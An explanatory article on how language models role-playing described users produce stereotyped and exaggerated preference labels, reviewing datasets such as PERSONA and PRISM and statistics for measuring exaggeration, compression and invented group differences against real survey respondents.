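# Stereotyped and exaggerated preferences when language models play described users

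## How a language model labels preferences for a described user

Developers train chat assistants partly on human preferences, which they collect by asking people to compare two replies to the same message and mark the one they like better. People disagree, so an assistant that adapts to each user needs data on who liked what. Collecting this data from real people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model instead. The model receives a short description of a user (a persona) and then rates replies, or chooses between them, in the role of that user. Each rating or choice is called a persona-conditioned label. Simulated users often fit the stereotype of their group more closely than the group's real members do, and a system trained on these labels can learn the stereotype.

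### From choices to rewards

The unit of the data is the preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a record of which response the user preferred. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs, so that it gives any response a number, the reward, which stands for how much people would like it. To connect rewards with choices they mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For responses A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a user prefers A is

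$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The chance that A is the favourite over B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.4, the difference is 1.1 and the chance is 75%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. In training, the developer adjusts the model until its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

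An ordinary reward model pools all users' preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer A and 40 prefer B. The best-fitting difference in reward between A and B is then about 0.4, and an assistant that follows the reward gives all 100 users A. More data of the same kind won't help the 40 who prefer B, because the model's input doesn't distinguish one user from another.

A personalized reward model takes information about the user as an additional input. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends r(x, y) to r(x, y, u), where x is the prompt, y the response and u the user. The crudest version puts a user ID in front of the prompt. Another trains a separate model for each person, which works if each person has supplied enough choices. Developers can also represent each user as a vector, a list of numbers that is either learned by training it to help predict the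 user's choices or computed from the user's past choices. Another option is to paste the most similar past choices into the prompt.

All of these need some history. A written profile needs none, which makes it attractive for new users. But the model then has only the description to infer what the person wants.

### Why developers simulate the users

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected preferences from real people. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, described themselves in a survey, held 8,011 conversations with language models and rated 68,371 responses. Each was paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, so participant pay alone came to nearly £16,000. The median participant held six conversations, and Dong and colleagues consider the dataset too small to model individual raters well. In a later human dataset, from *Cultivating Pluralism In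 Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the median was 26 conversations.

Simulating users is far cheaper than surveying real people. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) present the case for simulation, which is that a few calls to a model can do in minutes what a survey does in months for thousands of dollars. Simulated users are also always available. A developer who has changed a model wants to test the new version on the same users as the old one, but real participants drop out over time. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to the PRISM participants after two years and re-recruited 530 of them. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o play each of the 530. The simulated participants ranked the competing assistants much as the real ones did overall, but their individual judgements matched people's far less well than people's own repeated judgements did.

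### The PERSONA testbed

*PERSONA* is an early and much-used example of the method. In it, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 simulated Americans and produced 317,200 preference pairs for them, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-4.

To build the profiles, Castricato and colleagues sampled attributes from a US Census Bureau file of individual people's survey answers. GPT-4 discarded profiles that contradicted themselves, about 8.5% of the total. The researchers took scores for the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from published personality statistics. Core values, quirks and mannerisms came from a list compiled by hand, and GPT-4 filled in open-ended attributes such as lifestyle. The profiles cover 33 attributes in all.

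One of the resulting personas is a 73-year-old retired manager who was born in the Philippines. She is married, Christian and a liberal Democrat, has an income of $178,900, enjoys gardening and often gestures with her hands while speaking. Her gardening is individuating detail, meaning information about her that does not follow from her groups, but it doesn't help a model choose between two answers about euthanasia on her behalf. The model has to rely on her age, religion and party instead.

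Castricato and colleagues took their prompts from PRISM. They dropped any prompt that lacked a question mark or was shorter than five words, then had GPT-4 remove questions people would be unlikely to disagree on. That left 3,868 of the original 8,011 prompts. They assigned prompts to personas at random so that a model couldn't guess the user from the topic, since Kirk and colleagues had found some links in PRISM between who people were and which topics they raised.

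GPT-4 first answers the question without seeing the profile. It then sees the profile, criticises its answer from that person's point of view, and rewrites it. Castricato and colleagues assume that the persona prefers the rewrite and label it as preferred, without having a simulated user choose between the two answers. Each of the 1,586 personas received 200 such pairs, half for training and half for testing, for a total of 317,200.

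The instructions refer to the profile as "DEMOGRAPHIC" and tell GPT-4 to put itself in the demographic's shoes, which is close to asking for what is typical of a group. They forbid explicit mention of the persona's attributes. They also require the rewrite to be shorter than the original, so a reward model could do well on these pairs partly by favouring short answers.

Castricato and colleagues checked the assumption by having GPT-4 play each persona and choose between the two responses. It picked the rewrite 96% of the time, but this is weaker support than it looks because GPT-4 had also written the rewrite to suit the same profile. They also added single attributes to short three-attribute personas, measured how far the choices moved, and found that no one attribute overpowered the rest. This leaves open whether an attribute such as religion moves the simulated choices further than it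 moves real people's choices.

Castricato and colleagues then recruited 80 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and gave each of them one of 20 personas and ten questions. Agreement between GPT-4 and the participants mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the participants did not have to belong to the persona's demographic groups. Like GPT-4, they were imitating the persona, and they were told to ignore their own preferences. High agreement therefore means that people and GPT-4 share an idea of what, say, a 73-year-old Filipino-American Democrat would like, but that idea could be a stereotype. Castricato and colleagues list among the limitations that the labels may not mimic real preferences and may perpetuate stereotypes.

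### What later pipelines changed

Some developers still assume that the user prefers the tailored response. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) describes 10,000 training pairs in which the response written with the user's profile is labeled as chosen and the one written without it as rejected. Other developers now have the simulated user choose. In *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a model compares responses written from different viewpoints. It sees each pair in both orders and gets extra personal details when the persona doesn't include enough to decide between them.

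Newer methods also describe the user differently. *SynthesizeMe!* (2025) infers a written persona from a real user's earlier choices, so the persona need not include demographics. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the fixed profile with preferences that shift over a conversation, and adds noise. The noise addresses Dong and colleagues' observation that synthetic users are perfectly consistent by construction, while real people sometimes change their minds when asked the same thing twice.

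Some current work mixes human and simulated labels. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe that simulators represent some individuals worse than others, and they use a limited number of human labels where the simulated ones seem poorest. Their main experiments replace 20% of the simulated labels. In their model-training experiments, however, the "human" labels are also synthetic, so those results concern how to allocate human labels and cannot show how far the simulated users were from real ones.

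### One user and four kinds of error

Carol is an invented user whose persona describes her as a 54-year-old woman who lives in a small farming town and goes to church every week. The prompt is "My brother won't come to our mother's birthday because of an old quarrel over money. What should I do?" Response A appeals to forgiveness and family duty and suggests that the pastor might mediate. Response B advises leaving the brother alone and celebrating with the mother separately.

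The model playing Carol picks A, though nothing in her profile is about quarrels. Carol might prefer B, perhaps because she spent ten years carrying messages between two aunts who weren't speaking. A might still be the sensible guess. If 60% of women with this profile prefer A, it is the more likely answer for any one of them. But if the model picks A for 100 such women, about 40 of the labels will be wrong, and the training data will show a divided group as unanimous.

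*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes this pattern in survey answers. The model gives the answer typical of the profile, while real people who share a profile vary in their answers.

Several things can go wrong here, and they are easier to tell apart with ratings than with choices. When a group chooses between two responses, pushing it towards 100% for A automatically removes the disagreement within the group. Suppose instead that women rate response A from 1 to 10. The group gap is the difference between two groups' average ratings, and the within-group spread is how far members of one group typically are from their own group's average. The numbers below are made up.

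| | Religious rural women, average | Secular urban women, average | Within-group spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings of A | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Simulated, exaggeration | 8.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Simulated, compression | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Simulated, reversed difference | 5.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Real ratings of a soup recipe | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Simulated, invented difference | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |

Exaggeration is a simulated gap between groups that runs in the same direction as the real gap but is too large, for example five points when the real gap is one. Compression doesn't change the averages but makes members of a group too similar to one another. An invented difference is a simulated gap between groups that hardly differ in reality. A reversed difference is a simulated gap that runs in the opposite direction from the real one.

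These errors can occur together, and one model can be worse than another on one error but better on a second. When Suchecki and Florès compared two models on the same survey questions, the persona moved one model's answers further, but the other model's answers were more compressed. Chen and colleagues found inflated gaps between groups, invented gaps, and cases where the model picked the wrong group as the most extreme. With only two groups, that last error would reverse the gap.

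*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives a small example of a model producing a difference between men's and women's average ratings that the human raters didn't show. Four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was. Both groups averaged 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the men's ratings clustered near the middle and the women's split towards the ends. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's ratings averaged about 0.36 when it was given a man's profile and about 0.05 when it was given a woman's. Eight raters are too few to support conclusions about men and women in general.

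Caricature means that simulated group members fit a stereotype more closely than real members do, whether through exaggeration, compression or invented differences. Reversal needs separate treatment partly because it requires a different correction. A developer can correct an exaggerated gap by shrinking it, but a reversed gap would still run in the wrong direction.

Real groups differ, so a group difference in the labels is not in itself an error. In the US survey data that Chen and colleagues used, people's political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles. Suchecki and Florès gave their models much fuller profiles, which included country and personal values, and those profiles explained about 19% of the variation in real respondents' answers. A labeller that gave every persona the same labels would erase real differences. If simulated religious women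 rate response A two points higher than simulated secular women do, the gap may be too large, too small or exactly right, and only ratings from real women can show which.

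## How exaggeration is measured against real people

Researchers measure exaggeration by computing the same statistic on simulated answers and on real people's answers to the same question, then comparing the results. Different statistics detect different errors, and some give the same value for two quite different errors.

### The stereotyping index

Some of the variation in people's answers lies between groups, because the groups have different averages. The rest lies within groups. Eta-squared (η²) is the between-group part as a share of the total:

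$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{between-group variance}}{\text{between-group variance} + \text{within-group variance}}$$

At 0, knowing someone's group is no help in predicting their answer. At 1, the group determines the answer completely. Chen and colleagues compute η² for the model and for real people, and they call the difference the stereotyping index:

$$\Delta\eta^2 = \eta^2_{\text{model}} - \eta^2_{\text{human}}$$

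A positive index means that group membership explains more of the variation in simulated answers than in real ones.

Suppose two groups of equal size have real averages of +0.25 and −0.25, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Each average lies 0.25 from the overall average, so the between-group variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. The within-group variance is 1² = 1. Group membership therefore explains 0.0625 / 1.0625 = 5.9% of the total variance.

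| | Group averages | Standard deviation | η² | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | +0.25 and −0.25 | 1 | 5.9% | |
| Model doubles the gap | +0.5 and −0.5 | 1 | 20% | +0.14 |
| Model halves the spread | +0.25 and −0.25 | 0.5 | 20% | +0.14 |
| Model reverses the gap | −0.25 and +0.25 | 1 | 5.9% | 0 |

Exaggerating the gap between groups and compressing the spread within them produce the same index here because, with two equal groups, η² depends only on d, the gap divided by the standard deviation: η² = d² / (d² + 4). If d starts at 0.5, either doubling the gap or halving the spread raises it to 1. A model that doubled both would have an index of zero, as would a model that only reversed the direction of the gap, since squaring removes the sign. A model that invented a difference would have a positive index, but recognising the difference as invented requires the human η², which would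 be close to zero.

Eta-squared also requires numeric answers. Many persona-conditioned labels are choices between responses, and some survey options, such as "depends", have no place on a scale. For these Chen and colleagues use Cramér's V. It starts from a table that counts how many members of each group gave each answer. The chi-squared statistic (χ²) measures how far those counts depart from the ones you would expect if group and answer were unrelated. Then

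$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot m}}, \qquad \Delta V = V_{\text{model}} - V_{\text{human}}$$

where n is the number of answers and m is one less than the number of groups or the number of answer options, whichever is smaller. V also runs from 0 to 1. With two groups and two options it is simply the square root of η²: if 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large one prefer response A, V is 0.2 and η² is 0.04. So ΔV shows that a finding doesn't depend on how someone numbered the answers, but it mixes up exaggeration and compression just as the index does.

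### Gap ratio and spread ratio

To separate the two errors, a researcher has to report the gap and the spread individually. The gap ratio divides the simulated group gap by the real one:

$$G = \frac{\bar{x}^{\text{model}}_1 - \bar{x}^{\text{model}}_2}{\bar{x}^{\text{human}}_1 - \bar{x}^{\text{human}}_2}$$

Here x̄ is a group's average. A ratio above 1 means the simulation exaggerates the real gap, a ratio between 0 and 1 means it understates the gap, and a negative ratio means it reverses the difference. The ratio works badly for invented differences, because dividing by a real gap near zero gives a huge number or a random sign. Chen and colleagues therefore count a difference as invented if the real groups differ by at most 10 percentage points and the simulated ones by at least 25. They also measure the gap from the highest group to the lowest, which can't be negative, so they have to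 check separately whether the same group is highest in the real and simulated data.

The spread ratio divides the standard deviation within a simulated group by the one within the real group:

$$W = \frac{s^{\text{model}}_{\text{within}}}{s^{\text{human}}_{\text{within}}}$$

A value below 1 means the model understates the variation within the group. Too much variation is also an error, and *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) proposes an acceptance range with lower and upper limits.

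Spread has to be measured within each group. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares the spread of whole populations, and the simulated population had about a quarter of the real standard deviation. A shortfall that large is easy to see, but an exaggerated gap between groups can hide a smaller one. In the worked example, the real answers have a total variance of 1.0625. Simulated groups with averages of ±0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.65 have the same total variance, although the gap between them is 3.2 times the real one and their within-group standard deviation is 35% too small.

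*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) reports both ratios alongside explained variance. On one US survey, a Qwen model's gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.84 times the real one, and its within-party spread was 0.91 times the real one. For a Gemma model, the ratios were 1.76 and 0.56. Party explained 3.2 times the human share of the variation for Qwen and 4.3 times for Gemma. Gemma's share was higher because its answers varied much less within each party, even though its gap was slightly less inflated. Explained variance alone would therefore wrongly suggest that Gemma exaggerated the party gap more. The paper also compares pairs of human samples to measure how far the ratios stray from 1 by chance. The gap ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.09, and the spread ratio between 1.00 and 1.04.

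### Distance to a group's real answers

Two groups can share an average and still answer differently, as the men and women who rated the Reddit comment did. Occhipinti and colleagues compare whole distributions with the earth mover's distance. If the answers are piles of earth standing on the points of a scale, the distance is the amount of earth someone must move to turn one set of piles into the other, multiplied by how many points it has to travel. For a scale with K points,

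$$\text{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

where P_k is the share of the model's answers at point k or below, and Q_k the same share for the real group. They turn the distance into a score s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1), so that 1 is a perfect match. They then compute the score twice, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt:

$$\Delta s = s_{\text{with profile}} - s_{\text{without profile}}$$

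A negative Δs means that the profile moved the model away from the group it names.

For the Reddit comment, two of the four men chose the second of five points and two chose the third. Given a man's profile, the Llama model assigned probabilities of 0.12, 0.46, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.01 to the five points. Its cumulative probabilities differ from the men's cumulative shares by 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01 at the first four points. These differences add up to 0.35, so the score is 1 − 0.35/4 = 0.91. Without a profile, the score for the same men is 0.76. For women, a profile raises the score from 0.64 to 0.67.

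By this measure both profiles helped, because the model without a profile had rated the comment far more offensive than people did, and both profiles lowered the rating. Δs does not capture the invented difference between men and women because it is calculated separately for each group and leaves out the gap between them. Occhipinti and colleagues find the same pattern more widely. A profile tends to move ratings in one direction whichever group it names, and the score improves when that happens to correct a general error. They therefore also compare the shift that a profile causes with the group's real deviation from the average of all raters.

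Another weakness of the score is that a spread-out prediction tends to do well against a group whose answers are spread out, even if the model has no information about that group. As a check, Occhipinti and colleagues test whether the model's most likely answer is also the group's most common one.

### The homogenization rate and the honest guess

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, work with individuals. They took 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and had models answer 55 of its questions from each person's profile. A group's centre is the median real answer of its members on each question. The homogenization rate is the share of users whose simulated answers lie closer to their group's centre than their own real answers do:

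$$\text{HR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\lVert S_u - C_g \rVert < \lVert H_u - C_g \rVert\right)$$

S_u stands for user u's simulated answers, H_u for the user's real answers and C_g for the centre of the user's group. The double bars denote distance across all questions, and the term in brackets equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. To get a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues replace the simulated answers with those of another real member of the group. Either person is equally likely to be closer to the centre, so the baseline is about 50%.

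A model can score far above 50% without any false belief about the group, because an honest best guess would also score that high. A forecaster who knows only your age, education and occupation, and wants to minimize error, should guess the middle answer of people like you. If the forecaster does this for everyone in the group, every guess is at the centre and the rate is close to 100%. The 50% baseline is what a randomly drawn member of the group would score, so a best guess shouldn't be expected to match it.

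Zhong and colleagues also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recomputed the homogenization rate. For five of their seven models, the rate with the true labels was higher than chance on all six attributes. This links the shift in answers to the person's actual groups, but a model making its best guess from the profile would also pass the test. Their results for a small Qwen model are better evidence against that explanation, because using the profiles well would not have made its answers less accurate. Adding profiles lowered the average correlation between its answers and people's real ones from 0.60 to 0.55, while its homogenization rate was 69%.

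The rate can also miss exaggeration. Suppose a group's real ratings average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the model gives every member an 8.5. Only about a third of real members are more than 2 points from that average, so the rate is about 33%, well under the baseline. A high rate is a sign that the model's ratings are compressed around roughly the right average.

The same objection applies to the stereotyping index. If a forecaster assigns +0.25 to every member of one group in the worked example and −0.25 to everyone in the other, the forecasts don't vary within groups, so η² is 100% and the index is +0.94, even though the gap ratio is exactly 1. A gap ratio of 1 is not enough to validate a model either. *Necessary for What?* (2026) points out that researchers often validate a model by checking that it reproduces known links between demographics and answers, and that a model can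 pass this check by answering from the group label alone.

A fairer test measures how much the answers move from one profile to another, relative to the variation among real people. If a forecaster always gives the average answer for a profile, the guesses vary as much as those averages do. In the European survey data that Suchecki and Florès used, this is 19% of the variance of real answers. The profiles moved GPT-5-mini's answers by 47% of that variance and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 62%. The forecaster's guesses would also correlate at about 0.44 (the square root of 0.19) with individuals' real answers, while the two models' answers correlated at 0.26 and 0.28. A synthetic answer can be more typical of its profile than a real one without being a bad guess, but that doesn't explain why profiles moved the models' answers two to three times as much as they should have.

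### One answer or a probability for each

A model that estimates group preferences accurately can still exaggerate the differences between groups if it has to name each person's most likely answer instead of an average. Suppose 60% of rural women and 40% of urban women prefer response A, and the model estimates both figures exactly. Asked for one choice per person, it picks A for every rural woman and B for every urban woman. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 100, and η² from 4% to 100%. If the real shares were 65% and 55%, the model would pick A for everyone and the gap would disappear.

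Computing Chen and colleagues' index with the same formula for people and for models does not rule out distortion from the prompt format, although they argue that it does. As the example shows, the formula receives different kinds of input, a list of most likely answers from the model and a list of what people actually said.

Researchers can avoid this by collecting a probability for every option. Chen and colleagues ask the model to state these probabilities in a second version of their prompt. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar prompt and then draws an answer at random from the probabilities. Occhipinti and colleagues instead read the probabilities the model assigns to the five answer letters. With probabilities, the simulated shares in the example are 60% and 40%, and the gap is correct.

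If a researcher treats each woman's probability as her answer, every rural woman has a 0.6 and every urban woman a 0.4, so nothing varies within the groups and η² returns to 100%. Drawing one answer per person from that probability restores the variation within groups. Running a single-answer prompt several times is a poor substitute, since Suchecki and Florès found that the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation that real people show around the expected answer for their profile.

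When answers are drawn at random, a simulated person may answer differently each time, while real people mostly repeat themselves. When Bang and colleagues sharpened the probabilities of ordinary demographic personas until their answers were as consistent as real people's, each party collapsed onto its most common answers. But even with answers drawn from the full, unsharpened probabilities, the party gap in two open models was 1.4 to 1.8 times the real one, so the single-answer format cannot be the whole cause of the exaggeration.

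### What human data each measure needs

| Measure | Errors it responds to | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping index | Exaggeration, compression and invented differences, all mixed together | Counts of each answer in each group, on a numeric scale |
| Difference in Cramér's V | The same | Counts of each answer in each group, on any kind of question |
| Gap ratio | Exaggeration and reversal; invented differences only with a cutoff | Each group's average |
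| Spread ratio | Compression | Each group's standard deviation, or its counts |
| Change in earth mover's distance | Any error that moves a group away from its real answers, without identifying which | Answers from several members of the group to the same item |
| Homogenization rate | Compression around the real centre | Each person's own answers to many questions, plus those of their group |

Published survey tables are often enough for the first four, but comparing distributions on individual texts takes much more data. Occhipinti and colleagues had about six ratings per text before dividing the raters into groups, and they used at most two attributes per profile because narrower profiles left too few raters. Preference data have even fewer ratings per response. In PRISM, participants each rated replies in their own conversations, so for most responses there is no group of real people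 to compare with.

A small sample of simulated respondents can also inflate the measured exaggeration. Chen and colleagues estimated the human η² from the full survey, with thousands of answers per question, but the model's from only about 100 respondents. Even if politics had no effect on the simulated answers, seven political categories would by chance explain about 6% of the variation among 100 of them, against less than 0.1% among the human answers. This bias is too small to explain their largest differences, such as 60% or more in the models against 10% in people, but it could account for a good part of their median index on the US survey, which lay between +0.03 and +0.10. Drawing human samples of the same size would remove the bias.

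People's answers also contain noise. When people misread a question or answer on a whim, answers vary more within each group, so group membership looks less predictive than it is and the model looks more stereotyped by comparison. Measuring the size of this effect requires repeated answers from the same people. Suchecki and Florès instead assumed a range of reliability levels for the human answers, down to only half reliable, and the persona still explained more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's.

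## Comparisons with survey respondents

Large public surveys suit these comparisons because thousands of people have answered the same questions and described themselves in the same terms. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen et al.) compares four models with the respondents of two surveys.

### One protocol, two surveys

Chen and colleagues took the American answers from the 2016–2024 waves of the General Social Survey. They used 14,704 respondents and ten questions, on subjects such as happiness, abortion, gun permits and confidence in banks. They also used 16 questions from the World Values Survey, with 91,774 respondents in 63 countries. The American profiles listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The international profiles listed age group, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside.

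The models included Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model answered for about 100 respondents per question. One prompt format asked for a single answer, and the other asked for a probability for each option.

Chen and colleagues also built predictors that use no language model. They compared the models mainly with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American survey, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, and a logistic regression on the same attributes predicted 62.2%. No language model beat the table. Sonnet tied with it when giving probabilities, and the small Llama was eight or nine points behind. On the World Values Survey, the table got 38.8% right, while the models got between 17.0% and 24.9% with the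 single-answer prompt. None of them beat the table even with partial credit for near misses.

The lookup table also stereotypes, in that it gives the same answer for everyone in a demographic cell. If the models had given the typical answer for each profile, they would have matched the table. On the World Values Survey they fell 14 to 22 points short, so they were often wrong about which answer was typical.

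The largest exaggerations involved political views. One American survey question was whether it is much better for everyone if the man works outside the home and the woman takes care of home and family. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real respondents' answers, compared with 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%. The share of real respondents with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, so the simulated answers show a political divide that barely exists among real people.

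These are the extremes. The median stereotyping index was much smaller, between +0.03 and +0.08 on the American survey with the single-answer prompt, and between +0.03 and +0.14 on the World Values Survey. The index needs ordered answers, so the American median is based on only three of the ten questions, two of which are the gender-role and bank questions.

Cramér's V can be calculated for all ten questions. The median difference between Sonnet's V and that of people was +0.15, and the difference was clearly above zero in 22 of the 40 pairings of a question with a group. But V has the same small-sample problem as the index. With a yes-or-no question, seven political categories and 99 respondents, V would average about 0.24 even if politics had no effect on the answers.

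### What a reader of the simulated answers would conclude

Chen and colleagues then considered a team that uses simulated answers to decide which group to target. For each question, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups. Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Across all the models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 times on the American survey and from 2.0 to 4.7 times on the World Values Survey.

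Sonnet also ranked the wrong group highest in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. On the World Values Survey, 28% of its comparisons showed invented differences, and the share reached 41% for Haiku and the larger Llama. The most striking case was a question about whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, where the gap between education levels was under 5 points among real people and 74 points in the simulation.

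The small simulated samples probably make most of these figures too high as well. Suppose politics makes no difference to the answers, and half of every political group gives the high answer. With 99 respondents in seven equal groups of about 14 people, chance alone would put the highest group about 36 points above the lowest. That would count as an invented difference, and the choice of top group would be arbitrary. The problem is worse for countries, since 91 respondents per question can't give a usable share for each of 63 countries. Chen and colleagues report confidence intervals, but they get them by resampling the same 100 respondents, which doesn't remove this bias.

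A gap of 74 points is hard to explain this way, and so is a difference between 67% and 1.5%. The typical two- to fourfold exaggeration is less certain. Studies that kept the samples equal provide better evidence for it. Suchecki and Florès compared 14,000 simulated Europeans with the 14,000 real ones behind their profiles, and found that the profiles affected the simulated answers two to three times as much as the real ones. Bang and colleagues found party gaps 1.4 to 2.2 times the real ones on three American surveys. The exaggeration is real, but for a typical question about American politics, "roughly double" is a safer summary than "up to fourfold".

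### Probabilities and more capable models

Asking for a single answer can by itself exaggerate the gap between groups, because it can turn a 60% preference into a unanimous one. Chen and colleagues used a second format to test how much of the effect this explains. The table gives the median stereotyping index for each model.

| Model | US survey, single answer | US survey, probabilities | World survey, single answer | World survey, probabilities |
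|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.048 | +0.059 | +0.087 | +0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.081 | +0.104 | +0.107 | +0.103 |
| Llama, 8 billion | +0.026 | +0.026 | +0.030 | unusable |
| Llama, 70 billion | +0.051 | +0.031 | +0.136 | +0.054 |

The index does not fall for Sonnet, but for the larger Llama it falls by about 40% on the American survey and 60% on the World Values Survey. The comparisons for these two models are the ones to trust, because both models always returned valid probabilities. Haiku's output was invalid 40% of the time on the World Values Survey, and the small Llama's was invalid 57% of the time on the American survey and 85% of the time on the World Values Survey.

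Asking for probabilities did bring the overall mix of simulated answers closer to the real mix. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between the two on a scale where 0 means identical. On the American survey, it fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023, which is close to a perfect match. But the groups within that mix were still too far apart, so a developer who checks only the overall mix could wrongly conclude that asking for probabilities had solved the problem.

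More capable models did not do better. In every usable column of the table, the larger model of each family has the higher index. One possible reason is that a weaker model partly ignores the profile, so its groups differ less, but not because it represents them more accurately. Sonnet 4.6 is no longer a leading model, but the newest evidence is similar. Bang and colleagues queried OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol in October 2026, and it had the widest party gap of their three models. However, it answered all of a persona's questions together, while the other two answered them separately, so part of the gap may come from keeping its answers consistent with one another.

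The answers also depended on the order of the options, which should not matter. When Chen and colleagues reversed that order on the American survey, about 10% of the two Claude models' answers changed, compared with 1 to 3% when they repeated the same prompt.

### Beliefs that hang together too tightly

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, looked at how answers to different questions go together, whereas the studies discussed so far take one question at a time. They had 28 language models answer 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey in the role of demographic personas, and estimated how strongly each pair of answers correlated. Political scientists call the overall strength of these correlations constraint. In a highly constrained public, someone's view on gun permits is a good guide to their view on abortion,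 but real publics are only loosely constrained.

Barrie and Cerina measured constraint in two ways. The first is the share of all variation that lies along a single dimension, the one that captures the most. If all 52 questions correlated with one another at r, that share would be

$$\frac{1 + 51r}{52}$$

which is 12% for a correlation of 0.1 and 31% for 0.3. The second uses the determinant of the table of correlations. The determinant is 1 when no answer is related to any other, and 0 when at least one answer follows exactly from the rest. By these measures the simulated public was substantially more constrained than the real one. Too much of the variation lay along the main dimension, and the weaker secondary patterns found in real answers were missing. Secondary patterns matter because they hold, for instance, the people who are conservative about religion and left-wing about taxes.

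Exaggerated group gaps would by themselves make answers correlate more strongly. Suppose there are two groups, and membership explains a share η² of the variation in each of two answers. If nothing else connects the answers, they correlate at exactly η². When membership explains 5.9% of the variation in each answer, the correlation is 0.06. If a model doubles the gap between the groups on both answers, membership explains 20% and the correlation rises to 0.2. Barrie and Cerina tested for this effect by removing the part of the answers that the persona traits account for. Constraint fell far more for the models than for people, as you would expect if simulated beliefs agree mainly because they all follow from the same profile.

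Two other studies, using different questions, also found that simulated people's answers were more closely related to one another than real people's. In Bang and colleagues' data, answers on unrelated issues such as climate policy and veterans' health care correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly among simulated people as among real ones. Suchecki and Florès estimated that answers to 15 European survey questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions for people and about five for the models. Their models saw one question per prompt with no memory of earlier answers, so they can't have been adjusting each answer to fit the previous ones.

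One line in a simulated user's profile can therefore determine too many of the user's views. A model playing the churchgoing Carol might use her religion to infer her views on taxes and climate as well as on forgiveness.

### Traditional and religious personas

The share of variation explained by group membership does not show which group's answers were exaggerated. The 60 to 69% for gender roles could mean that conservative personas were too traditional, that liberal personas were too egalitarian, or both.

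The closest evidence comes from questions about authority. Suchecki and Florès compared models with real Europeans on whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values children should learn. The profile explained 23% of the variance in real people's answers. In each model's answers, the same profiles produced variance equal to 122% of the real variance, so simulated people who differed only by profile varied more than the whole real population. On whether the country needs loyalty towards its leaders, the figures were 16% for people, 72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 83% for GPT-5-mini. More than half of GPT-5-mini's predictable variation on the loyalty question came from two lines of the profile, one about following rules and one about wanting a strong government.

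On average, though, the simulated respondents agreed with obedience less than real ones did, by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. They were also slightly less religious. The models shifted the responses as a whole away from traditional views and also exaggerated the difference between traditional and non-traditional profiles. A developer who measured only the average would find a liberal bias, and correcting it would not remove the exaggeration.

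Individual cases are easy to misinterpret. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a Protestant woman with little formal education who agreed that being a housewife is just as fulfilling as working for pay. The model playing her strongly agreed, and cited her religion and schooling as the reason. Yu and colleagues present this as a case where the model's arguments supported the statement whatever the profile, so a secular persona might have produced the same answer, even though it looks like a religious stereotype. In their other example, the model was less traditional than the person it played. A man born in the 1970s agreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl, and the model strongly disagreed.

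### Flattened groups and exaggerated groups

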